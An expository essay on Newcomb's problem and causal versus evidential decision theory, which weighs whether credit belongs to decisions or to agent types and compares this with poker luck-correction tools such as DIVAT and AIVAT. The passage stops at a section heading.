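# Crediting decisions or decision procedures: how to rate the choices of a winning agent

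## What is being credited when an agent wins?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its options. Decision theorists use utility, a number, to measure how much the agent values an outcome. In ordinary life, luck aside, good decisions and high utility go together, so it rarely matters whether we credit a good result to the choice or to something about the agent. It does matter in Newcomb's problem, where the agents who end up rich are the ones who turned down an extra $1,000 they could have taken. Theorists still disagree about whether those agents chose well.

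The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this except her forecast. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a predictor who has been right 99% of the time.

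| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one, which is the argument for taking both boxes. The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

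Small changes to the set-up can dissolve the puzzle, so Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions it requires. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. She is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. The agent also cares only about the money from this one episode, and so has no reason to one-box for the sake of a reputation. Neal favours two-boxing against any predictor that present technology allows, but notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

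### Two ways to compute expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difficulty lies in choosing the probabilities. A student deciding whether to study for an exam might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. The expected utility is therefore 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

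So the calculation has to reflect some connection between the act and the result. But studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it, so we can't determine from the student's case which connection matters.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), evidence counts. The agent weights each state of the world S by its probability conditional on the act A:

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

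Under causal decision theory (CDT), only causation counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several versions of the formula, of which a compact one comes from the philosopher David Lewis:

Causal expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. For the student, one such hypothesis is that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Her act doesn't influence which hypothesis is true, so the probability of K is not adjusted for the act.

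Now let utility equal dollars and let the predictor be 99% accurate. By EDT:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing is far ahead, and it would still lead with a much less accurate predictor. At 95% accuracy, the figure in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the totals are 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, two-boxing comes out ahead only when accuracy drops below 50.05%.

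For CDT the agent needs her probability that the million is already in the box. Call it p.

One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly 1,000, whatever p is.

Suppose the agent fully expects to two-box, and so puts p at 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth 11,000 to her by both CDT and EDT. Both sides agree that two-boxers should expect a low payout, but they disagree about the option she turns down. One-boxing is worth 990,000 to her by EDT, while by CDT it is worth 10,000 because the opaque box is almost certainly empty and taking it alone would not fill it.

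Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses notation from statistics to make the contrast clear. E(U | A = a) is the average utility among the agents who in fact do a. E(U(a)) is the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made every agent do a. Sjölander points out that both quantities can be used to compare acts, but not the theories that lead agents to them. To rank theories, he uses E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everyone in a population followed decision theory d.

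### Decisions, policies, procedures and types

Several things about a one-boxer could take the credit for the million, and ordinary speech runs them together.

A decision is a single choice on a particular occasion, such as an agent's choice this afternoon to leave the clear box behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the usual view, the options in a decision must be under the agent's direct control, so that she can adopt any of them immediately and at will. A sequence of choices doesn't qualify as an option, because she can carry it out only by making each choice when its time comes.

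A policy is a rule that specifies an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the agent might be in. "One-box whenever a reliable predictor has filled the boxes" and "toss a coin and one-box on heads" are each part of a policy.

A decision procedure is the method or program that produces the agent's decisions. Two procedures can work very differently and still yield the same policy, meaning the same decision in every situation. For example, one program might calculate the evidential expected utilities each time and pick the option with the larger one, while another might look up the answer in a table that a programmer had filled in from the same formula.

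In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function, which more than one physical system can compute. Two working calculators agree on a sum although neither affects the other, and in the same way an accurate predictor's model of an agent agrees with the agent. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, so she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

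The puzzle also arises without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms who know that they reason in the same way. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other twin's choice replacing the forecast. A CDT agent defects, and so does her twin, so each gets $1,000.

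An agent type is the feature of the agent on which the predictor bases the forecast. It might be the agent's brain state at the time of the examination, or its program if the agent is a machine, but it need not be the agent's decision procedure. Neal allows the predictor to consult an agent's height, head size, course grades and place of birth, and the problem doesn't rule out a good forecast based on facts like these.

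Sjölander considers a predictor who goes by age, sex and education alone. Giving everybody a new decision theory would change none of her forecasts, so a population of CDT agents would end up $1,000 a head richer than a population of EDT agents. If she can also detect which theory an agent follows, from eye movements or neural activity, the EDT population ends up richer once a switch from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing forecast by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the standard prizes that ratio is one in a thousand, so a very slight ability to detect the agent's theory is enough. But the claim that one-boxers get rich because of how they decide holds only if the predictor has some such ability, since otherwise age, sex and education determine who gets the million.

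Actual utility is what an agent receives, while expected utility is the probability-weighted average of what she might receive. With a 99% predictor, about one one-boxer in a hundred gets nothing, and about one two-boxer in a hundred gets $1,001,000, the best result available. Neither result is much of a guide to how well the person chose. When Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents by "utility achieved", they mean the average that each would get by facing the same problem repeatedly. That average is only a standard of comparison, because under Neal's conditions the agent is not trying to do well over a series of repetitions.

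### The 2013 exchange on credit

In 2013 a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, writing as PhilosophyStudent, recast the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers as one about credit. Many on the forum were confident one-boxers, and their main argument was that rationality is about winning and one-boxers win. PhilosophyStudent sympathized with both sides and set out the two-boxer's answer without endorsing it. In this answer, the two-boxer agrees that rationality is about winning, that winning means ending up with the most utility, and that the one-boxing agent is the winning agent. The remaining question is how much of an agent's utility one can attribute to the decision.

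PhilosophyStudent suggested thinking about how to attribute utility to an agent's blue hair. A reasonable method is to ask what the hair caused. Another user, Strilanc, protested that by this method two-boxing looks terrible, since its effect is to get the agent $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. PhilosophyStudent replied by splitting the credit between the decision and the agent type:

| What receives the credit | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
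|---|---|---|
| The decision | 0 | 1,000 |
| The agent type | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

On these figures, two-boxing is the winning decision even though the one-boxer is the winning agent. PhilosophyStudent added that two-boxers who call Newcomb's problem unfair need not mean anything more than this mismatch.

The figures assume a predictor who never errs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected credits for the types become 990,000 and 11,000, and the credits for the decisions don't change. In the table as it stands, the one-boxing entries add up to the million that the agent takes home, but the two-boxing entries add up to 2,000, although a two-boxer takes home only 1,000. PhilosophyStudent had warned of some double counting. The two-boxer's type causes her to take both boxes, so the $1,000 from the clear box is counted under both the type and the decision.

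The zero for one-boxing also depends on the baseline, the alternative against which one measures a gain. PhilosophyStudent left out the contents of the opaque box because the agent gets them either way. If the baseline is instead taking neither box, and the opaque box is full, one-boxing causes a gain of 1,000,000 and two-boxing causes a gain of 1,001,000. This change doesn't weaken the argument for two-boxing, which uses only the difference of 1,000.

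The top row of the table is based on what we can call the locally causal criterion, under which we rate a decision by the utility it causes, holding fixed everything it does not cause. Under the rival policy-level criterion, we rate a policy or procedure by the utility we expect from having it, and a decision by whether the best policy or procedure yields it. If the predictor responds to how agents decide, one-boxing meets the policy-level criterion but not the locally causal one.

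A user called Creutzer rejected the terms of the table, arguing that an agent's decision and type can't be separated. PhilosophyStudent replied that by "decision" the two-boxer means something the agent can make true or false at will, and by "type" whatever the predictor based the forecast on, such as the agent's brain state at that time. PhilosophyStudent added that if the two were the same, CDT would one-box as well.

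Robert_Unwin, another participant, preferred to look for types of agent, described as programs, that do well across many decision problems. He offered three arguments against putting single decisions at the centre:

1. Looking back at which decisions caused high utility is useful in casino games and poker, but the agent-centred view already explains why.
2. A local criterion, by which an agent picks the act that will cause the most utility and ignores its earlier acts and commitments, is inadequate for winning.
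3. It might be possible to assign responsibility for utility to particular aspects of an agent, such as the rules or axioms that lead it to one-box.

For the second argument, he relied on Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. In the last two, an agent can profit from being disposed to pay at a moment when paying brings it nothing. He described the third argument as only a sketch.

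The third argument also uses a different idea of an agent type. PhilosophyStudent's example was a brain state, which can cause a forecast. Robert_Unwin had in mind something closer to a formal system. He held that the one-boxer's type logically determines her utility rather than causing it, somewhat as a single axiom can determine that a whole system is inconsistent. He meant logical dependence, which holds when two things follow from the same computation although neither causes the other.

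PhilosophyStudent generally agreed with him and granted that some way of attributing utility other than by causation might turn out to be better. But PhilosophyStudent maintained that crediting a decision with what it causes was still one natural method, and that two-boxers who used it still cared about winning and had not twisted the word's meaning.

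## Why credit a decision only with what it causes?

The boxes in Newcomb's problem can make it feel as if leaving the clear one behind helps to fill the opaque one. The philosopher James Joyce has a version without boxes, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*. On a Monday, a rich psychologist who is good at predicting people stops an agent on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he predicted whether she would take it. He paid $1,000,000 into her account that day if he expected her to refuse, and nothing if he expected her to accept.

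Refusing the bill corresponds to one-boxing and accepting it to two-boxing, with the same payoffs as before. In this version, though, it is hard to imagine that refusing the bill puts money in the account. The dominance argument for accepting it runs as follows:

1. Either the psychologist paid in the million on Friday or he didn't.
2. Nothing the agent does on Monday influences which of these is true.
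3. If he paid it in, she will have $1,001,000 by accepting and $1,000,000 by refusing.
4. If he didn't, she will have $1,000 by accepting and nothing by refusing.
5. An agent should not choose an act if another act would leave her better off in every state of the world, and she has no influence over which state is actual.
6. So she should accept.

Step 2 is essential, as a case in Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* shows. An extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will leave her windshield alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't, and she has every reason to believe him. A new windshield costs $1,000. When she comes back, the windshield will be either broken or intact, and in both cases she would be $10 better off if she hadn't paid. She should obviously still pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact.

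Defenders of EDT accept steps 1 to 4 but reject step 5, because they use a different sense of independence. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, CDT requires states that the act doesn't influence, while EDT requires states whose probability doesn't change given the act. Refusing the bill is strong evidence of a deposit on Friday, so by EDT the agent is in much the same position as the moviegoer. A causal theorist replies that the moviegoer can save her windshield, but the agent can't affect whether there is a deposit on Friday.

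Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses a watch to illustrate the difference between being evidence for something and causing it. Learning that I own a Rolex gives me good evidence that I am rich, but buying one makes me poorer. Stalnaker (1980) made a similar point about Newcomb's problem in a letter to Lewis. Someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million, and if she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. This gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since a different choice would have changed the fair odds on the bet without changing what was in the box.

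A related argument appeals to what the agent would do if she knew more. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, traces it to Nozick. If the agent could see her bank balance, she would accept the $1,000 whatever the balance was. She knows this in advance, so it seems she should defer to her better-informed self and accept it now.

EDT agents also take the $1,000 once they have seen the balance, because their choice is then no longer evidence about it, so they avoid looking. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells calculates that against a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 to keep the contents of the opaque box hidden until after her choice. That is odd for someone who cares only about money. But Wells grants that when the fee is smaller, agents who pay it still end up richer on average than CDT agents who look.

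Some two-boxers still think that step 5 is false. Spencer and Wells imagine a predictor who tries to frustrate people. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected her to take one box, he put $100 in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Since the boxes always hold $100 in total, their causal expected utilities add up to 100 whatever the agent believes about the forecast. At least one box is therefore worth 50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet if she takes a box, she should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells hold that she should take the envelope, and they turn such cases into counterexamples to the dominance principle. They still favor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the agent there knows which act would bring the better outcome, while the frustrated agent doesn't.

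### Credit needs a baseline

To turn the causal view into a rule for assigning credit, we have to say what the decision is compared with:

Causal credit of act A against baseline B = causal expected utility of A − causal expected utility of B

Both terms use the same probability that the million is there. For the two possible contents of the opaque box, the credits are:

| Baseline | One-boxing, box full | Two-boxing, box full | One-boxing, box empty | Two-boxing, box empty |
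|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking neither box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One-boxing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Two-boxing | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The baseline cancels when we subtract one act's credit from the other's, so two-boxing gets 1,000 more credit than one-boxing in every row. But the credit for one-boxing alone can be a million, zero or negative.

PhilosophyStudent's 2013 table mixes baselines. It measures the credit for decisions against one-boxing, but the credit for agent types against having no money.

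A consistent account can start with a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000. If we change the forecast but not her decision, she gains $1,000,000. If we then change her decision too, she loses $1,000 and becomes a one-boxer with $1,000,000. The two changes add up to the $999,000 difference between the one-boxer's winnings and the two-boxer's. On this accounting, the one-boxer's decision has a credit of −$1,000, and the forecast accounts for all of her advantage.

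In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer called Chloe argues that we should compare what an agent has with what she would have had by choosing the alternative. It might seem simpler to compare the agent's wealth before and after she chooses. Erica, a one-boxer, does this when she suggests that her choice earned her a million, since her fortune grew by a million. Chloe replies with a version in which the million goes into the bank the day before, much as in Joyce's story. Erica would still leave the $1,000 behind, but her fortune wouldn't grow at all. As the two versions differ only in how the money is delivered, Chloe concludes that the change in wealth is the wrong comparison.

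This fits how we judge people who inherit money. An heir's large fortune doesn't make him a wise investor. To find out whether he is one, we ask what the fortune would have been if he had invested differently. Chloe takes creating wealth, rather than having it, to be the sign of a rational chooser.

In other problems, the comparison depends on the probabilities, which can change with the act the agent expects to choose. Gallow describes a game with two doors and a predictor who is right 80% of the time and hides $100 behind the door she expects the agent not to open. Anyone who opens the black door averages $20 and would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The same is true with the colors reversed, so each choice has a credit of −60 relative to the other. Chloe answers that an unavoidable loss is forgivable, and that an agent should pick the act that squanders less.

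Chloe's rule is harder to accept in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Takers of X average $10 but would have had $20 from Y, so they squander $10 on average. Takers of Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so they squander $70. By Chloe's rule the agent should therefore take X, although she can foresee that people who take Y do twice as well. Chloe accepts this result, but Erica thinks it silly, and it is certainly a serious drawback of judging an act by what the alternative would have yielded.

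In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan objects to the comparison itself. He argues that "getting more than I would have got" can justify an act only if it gives the agent some further aim that she can state without a "would". Suppose a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made, and believes the rival would have made $1 million. He then aims to make more than $1 million, which gives him a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. A committed two-boxer believes the opaque box is empty, so her corresponding aim is to get more than nothing. But she also believes that if she takes one box she will get a million, which meets the same aim. Noonan concludes that any reason she has to two-box is an equally good reason to one-box.

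A causal theorist can answer that the two-boxer's aim is money, and that she considers what would happen only when she compares ways of getting it. Likewise, the moviegoer wants an intact windshield, not one in better shape than it would otherwise have been. Noonan could still ask why the two-boxer compares acts by what would happen rather than by what she expects to happen given each act, but his objection would then be the original dispute between CDT and EDT.

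### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) from the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, the million wasn't there, and taking one box would have got them nothing. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that she "pre-rewards" them, since the irrational act doesn't cause the reward. Joyce gave a similar reply in 1999.

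Lewis hoped to show that everyone should accept this moral, whatever their theory of rational choice, and admitted that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that she will now leave the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. One-boxing costs $1,000, so by EDT it is irrational if it raises the probability of the million by less than one in a thousand. There are three cases:

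- If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it. It then becomes excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational.
- If two-boxing is irrational, she rewards that, and it becomes rational in the same way.
- If the two acts tie, neither is irrational and she never leaves the million. One-boxing then has no advantage to make up for the lost $1,000, so the acts don't tie after all.

The predictor therefore can't carry out her announced plan. If people know that she is rewarding a choice, EDT counts that choice as rational, so an EDT agent can consistently refuse to believe that anyone could openly reward irrationality. Lewis called the result a standoff.

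Causal theorists can still point out that EDT agents face the same taunt. Gibbard and Harper discuss a variant in which the agent sees what is in the opaque box before choosing. CDT and EDT agents then both take the extra $1,000, and tend to find the opaque box empty. In Gallow's dialogue a third player, Fred, sees a million in his box, leaves the $1,000 behind anyway and goes home richer than Erica and Chloe. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, so she can't hold that the richest player always chose best. She replies that a fair comparison requires players with the same evidence, and Fred knew his box was full while she knew hers was empty. Chloe's stricter requirement is that the players have the same amount of money available.

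Wells defends Chloe's requirement with a problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer but loses $1,000 a month by leaving the second box, while Green could not have done better. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks this property plays the same role as blue eyes, because people who have it often get the chance to win a million and other people rarely do.

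I doubt this comparison would persuade a one-boxer. Blue and Green know their eye color, so their choices give them no further evidence about what is in the box, and by EDT both should take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan showed, and her choice is evidence about it. But the comparison does establish that one person can end up richer than another without having chosen better.

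Wells goes further and looks for a problem where everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, the agent gains $1,000 by taking it for free and loses $2,000 by paying.

Wells now adds a predictor, who forecasts whether the agent will buy the box, and a light. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the check and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to buy. In the other two cases she tosses a coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfectly reliable, the evidential expected utilities after looking are:

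| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | 3,000 | −3,667 |
| Take it for free | 2,667 | −4,000 |

Buying has the higher value in both columns. When the light is on, for example, a buyer can be certain of the check, because the light would be off if the box held an invoice and buying had been forecast. But an EDT agent can foresee that if she looks at the light, she will buy whatever it shows and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both agents the check half the time, so worse opportunities don't explain the EDT agent's worse result.

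Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, disputes this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells has not presented any single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in the example, and EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. If he is right, Wells's argument against EDT fails. The causal reply to the taunt doesn't depend on that argument, because the reply only has to explain why CDT agents are poor in Newcomb's problem.

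Ahmed also attacks the causal reply directly, calling it the "opportunity defence". In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), he compares Newcomb's problem with examples devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Typically, a person in these examples acts on her own decision, unaware that a device would have intervened if she had been about to decide otherwise. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't also use the opportunity defence for two-boxers. His argument leaves the defence open to people who reject that view of Frankfurt's examples.

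In *Richness and rationality*, Bales agrees with Lewis that the taunt leads to deadlock. That seems right, because the taunt works only if the million counts in favor of the one-boxers' decision, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

### Can a decision be separated from the agent's type?

In 2013, Creutzer refused to separate the decision from the agent's type, arguing that the type fixes the decision. To credit two-boxing with an extra $1,000 when the box is full, we have to imagine an agent who is a one-boxer when the predictor examines her and a two-boxer when she chooses. Creutzer thought this logically impossible. Another user, Qiaochu_Yuan, complained that two-boxers treat decisions as if they had no causes.

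PhilosophyStudent replied that two-boxers can agree that decisions have causes. They only need a method for finding out what a decision affects, and the method is to model an intervention. In a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's earlier brain state to the forecast, and from there to the contents of the opaque box. Another runs from the brain state to her decision. To find the effects of two-boxing, we remove the arrow into the decision, set the decision to two-boxing and see what changes further along. The payoff changes and the contents of the box don't:

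P(full | do(one-box)) = P(full | do(two-box)) = P(full)

Here "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an act that we set from outside. Medical researchers do something similar when they assign a drug at random. If doctors mostly give the drug to their sickest patients, the people who take it may die more often even though it helps them. Random assignment breaks the link between sickness and treatment, so the results show what the drug does. It doesn't imply that doctors normally prescribe drugs for no reason. Greene likewise describes the causal way of rating acts as an experiment in which the act is the independent variable.

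Another participant, pjeby, asked what would happen if the predictor scanned the agent's brain at the moment of decision, and how scanning a fraction of a millisecond earlier could make any difference. PhilosophyStudent answered that timing matters only as a sign of whether the decision affects the scan. CDT recommends one-boxing if it does and two-boxing if it doesn't, however short the interval. This is consistent, though it means that a fortune can depend on a tiny detail of how the scanner works.

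If the predictor is fallible, the combination that Creutzer called impossible does sometimes occur, when a two-boxer finds a full box. His objection is stronger when the agent is certain that things beyond her influence determine what she does. Kment discusses a bet of Ahmed's in which she is. The agent must either raise her arm or keep it down, and the payoff depends on whether the past and the laws of nature together guarantee that she keeps it down:

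| | Guaranteed to keep it down | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

She has no influence over the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, so her causal credit for raising it is 9. By the dominance argument, she should raise it. But she is certain that the past and the laws determine everything, so she knows that she will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she keeps it down. The other two outcomes can't happen.

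Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. He proposes that an agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts unaffected by her decision determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. If she is unsure which assumption is true, she should weight the two results by how probable each assumption is. On this view, Creutzer was right that it matters whether something outside the agent's influence fixes her decision. Kment must therefore reject the dominance principle in its general form, and his account departs from standard CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

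Fusco defends CDT against a related argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga sets up two choices. The first is a bet on whether a well-supported deterministic theory is true. The second is a Newcomb problem whose prizes depend on the past conditions from which that theory predicts the agent's act. He proves that no single way of evaluating acts can lead the agent both to bet on the theory and to two-box, given certain assumptions, including that her probabilities are the same in both choices. Fusco replies that learning what the prizes are can reasonably change how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act, and so change her other probabilities too. This reply doesn't help with the arm bet, because CDT rates raising the arm $9 higher whatever the probabilities.

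## What do lotteries, casino games and poker show?

Robert_Unwin's first argument for rating agents rather than single decisions began with a lottery. A player loses nine times and wins on the tenth, so only his last choice of numbers caused a win. Robert_Unwin doubted that this difference was interesting. If the player loses money on average, he has a bad way of deciding about lotteries, and it produced the winning ticket as well as the nine losing ones.

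PhilosophyStudent replied that this is why we rate decisions by their expected results rather than their actual ones. By that standard, both the man's decisions and his agent type were flawed. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1,000,000. Each purchase has an expected value of −$1, including the one that won, and the habit of buying ten tickets has an expected value of −$10. Rating the habit therefore gives the same total as rating the ten purchases separately.

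Expected value depends on what the player knows. In *Is there a perfect system for winning at poker?*, Northcott recalls losing a big hand to an opponent who needed one of about four cards out of 46 unseen ones. If the opponent had to risk 20 chips to win 200, he would lose 0.87 chips on average. But the card he needed was already on top of the deck, and a magician who had tracked it through the shuffle would have known the bet was certain to win. Northcott concludes that we can call a result lucky only relative to some normal level of knowledge. Likewise, CDT uses the agent's own probability that the opaque box is full, although its contents are already settled.

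Roulette is the easiest case for rating decisions one at a time. An American wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, so a $1 bet on red wins $1 with probability 18/38 and loses $1 with probability 20/38. Its expected value is −1/19 of a dollar, or about −5 cents. The wheel doesn't respond to the gambler. The chance of red is 18/38 whatever he bets now, whatever he bet before and whatever system he follows. For any system of bets on red:

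Expected result of the system = −(1/19) × expected total amount staked

This holds even if the gambler bases each stake on earlier spins, for example by doubling it after every loss. The value of the whole policy is the sum of the expected values of the bets, so an analyst who rates each bet by what it causes misses nothing about the policy.

This fits Robert_Unwin's claim that the agent-centred view explains why crediting individual acts is useful in such games. If nobody is simulating the agent and no other agent's choice is logically tied to hers, the best agent is the one whose decisions cause the most utility. He also imagined someone who comes across Newcomb's problem without knowing how the boxes get filled. To this observer, the CDT agents would seem to earn their money, while the EDT agents would seem to throw away $1,000 and have bizarrely good luck.

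### Separating skill from luck in poker

Poker analysts have to separate skill from luck because chip totals alone are a poor guide to who played well. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan ran matches between two programs, one that always calls (matches the opponent's bet) and one that always raises (increases it). Neither has an advantage, so the long-run average result is exactly zero. Yet after 100,000 games, one was about 2,600 small bets ahead (a small bet is the fixed unit of betting in the early rounds).

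Their first scoring tool compared each decision with what the player would have done if everyone's cards had been face up. It penalized players for betting a very strong hand whenever the opponent happened to hold a stronger one. It also favored cautious players, who reach the last round with a doubtful hand less often. Billings and Kan replaced it with the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, or DIVAT, which has a more realistic baseline. For each round, DIVAT works out how the betting would have gone if both players had bet according to the strength of their own cards, without bluffs or traps. It then uses all the cards to calculate what the departure from that baseline was worth:

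DIVAT credit = equity after the actual betting − equity after the baseline betting

A player's equity is his share of the pot, averaged over all the cards that might still come, minus what he has put in. This has the same form as the formula for causal credit, with the honest line of play as the baseline.

In one of their examples, Alfred holds an ace and a king, and Betty holds a seven and a six:

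| Stage | Departure from the baseline | Alfred's credit, in small bets |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | Betty raises with a weak hand and Alfred re-raises | +0.207 |
| Three shared cards | Alfred checks, Betty bets and Alfred raises | +0.527 |
| Fourth shared card | Betty calls a bet when the baseline is to fold | +0.727 |
| Fifth shared card | None | 0 |

Alfred loses 11 small bets on the hand because the fifth card happens to give Betty the best hand possible, but he earns a total credit of about 1.46 small bets. In two matches between the crude programs, DIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 5.5. In the match where one program had seemed to be winning by 0.026 small bets a game, DIVAT put the difference at 0.0009.

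Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, take a more general approach, which adds a correction to the result for every chance event:

Correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

Suppose a player's prospects average zero before the deal, and she gets a hand worth an estimated 30 chips. The correction takes 30 chips off her result. If we know the odds of each deal, these corrections average zero over many hands, even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favor anyone in the long run. Good estimates also remove most of the luck.

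AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's own choices, provided the analyst knows the probability of each choice. Good poker players have to choose at random some of the time, since otherwise opponents could infer their cards from their bets. If a program bluffs with half of its worthless hands, AIVAT treats which of those hands it bluffs on as luck. The program's score therefore reflects its policy of bluffing half the time, and it gets no credit for happening to bluff at a good moment.

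Burch and colleagues tested the method on 44,852 games between the program DeepStack and 33 professional players. It cut the standard deviation by 85%, so an analyst needs 44 times fewer games to reach the same conclusion. DeepStack's average win, with its margin of error, was 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per game before the correction and 486 ± 40 after it. One professional, Dmitry Lesnoy, finished 87 ± 753 ahead of DeepStack, but after the correction DeepStack was 411 ± 138 ahead of him.

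The analyst must choose the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals. Pluribus had lost chips overall, but an earlier AIVAT analysis had shown it to be superhuman, a finding they don't dispute. By fitting the estimates to the recorded hands afterwards, they could make all fourteen players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than two big blinds a hand, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. They also found a legitimate way to reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, by giving less weight to results whose estimates are uncertain, though this can introduce some bias.

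These tools were built for poker, but their luck correction could also be applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose half the players are one-boxers and half are two-boxers, the predictor is 99% accurate, and we treat the filling of the opaque box as a chance event. Across all players, the box is full half the time. Correcting everyone's winnings at those odds lowers the one-boxers' average from $990,000 to $500,000 and raises the two-boxers' average from $11,000 to $501,000. The two-boxers are then ahead by $1,000, which is the causal credit for taking the second box.

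However, a one-boxer's box is full 99% of the time and a two-boxer's only 1%. If the corrections use these odds, they average zero within each group, and the averages return to $990,000 and $11,000. An analyst who wants to remove luck from the score therefore has to decide first whether the million was luck, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. A poker analyst can avoid this decision because a fair shuffle doesn't depend on who is playing.

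### A bluffing game

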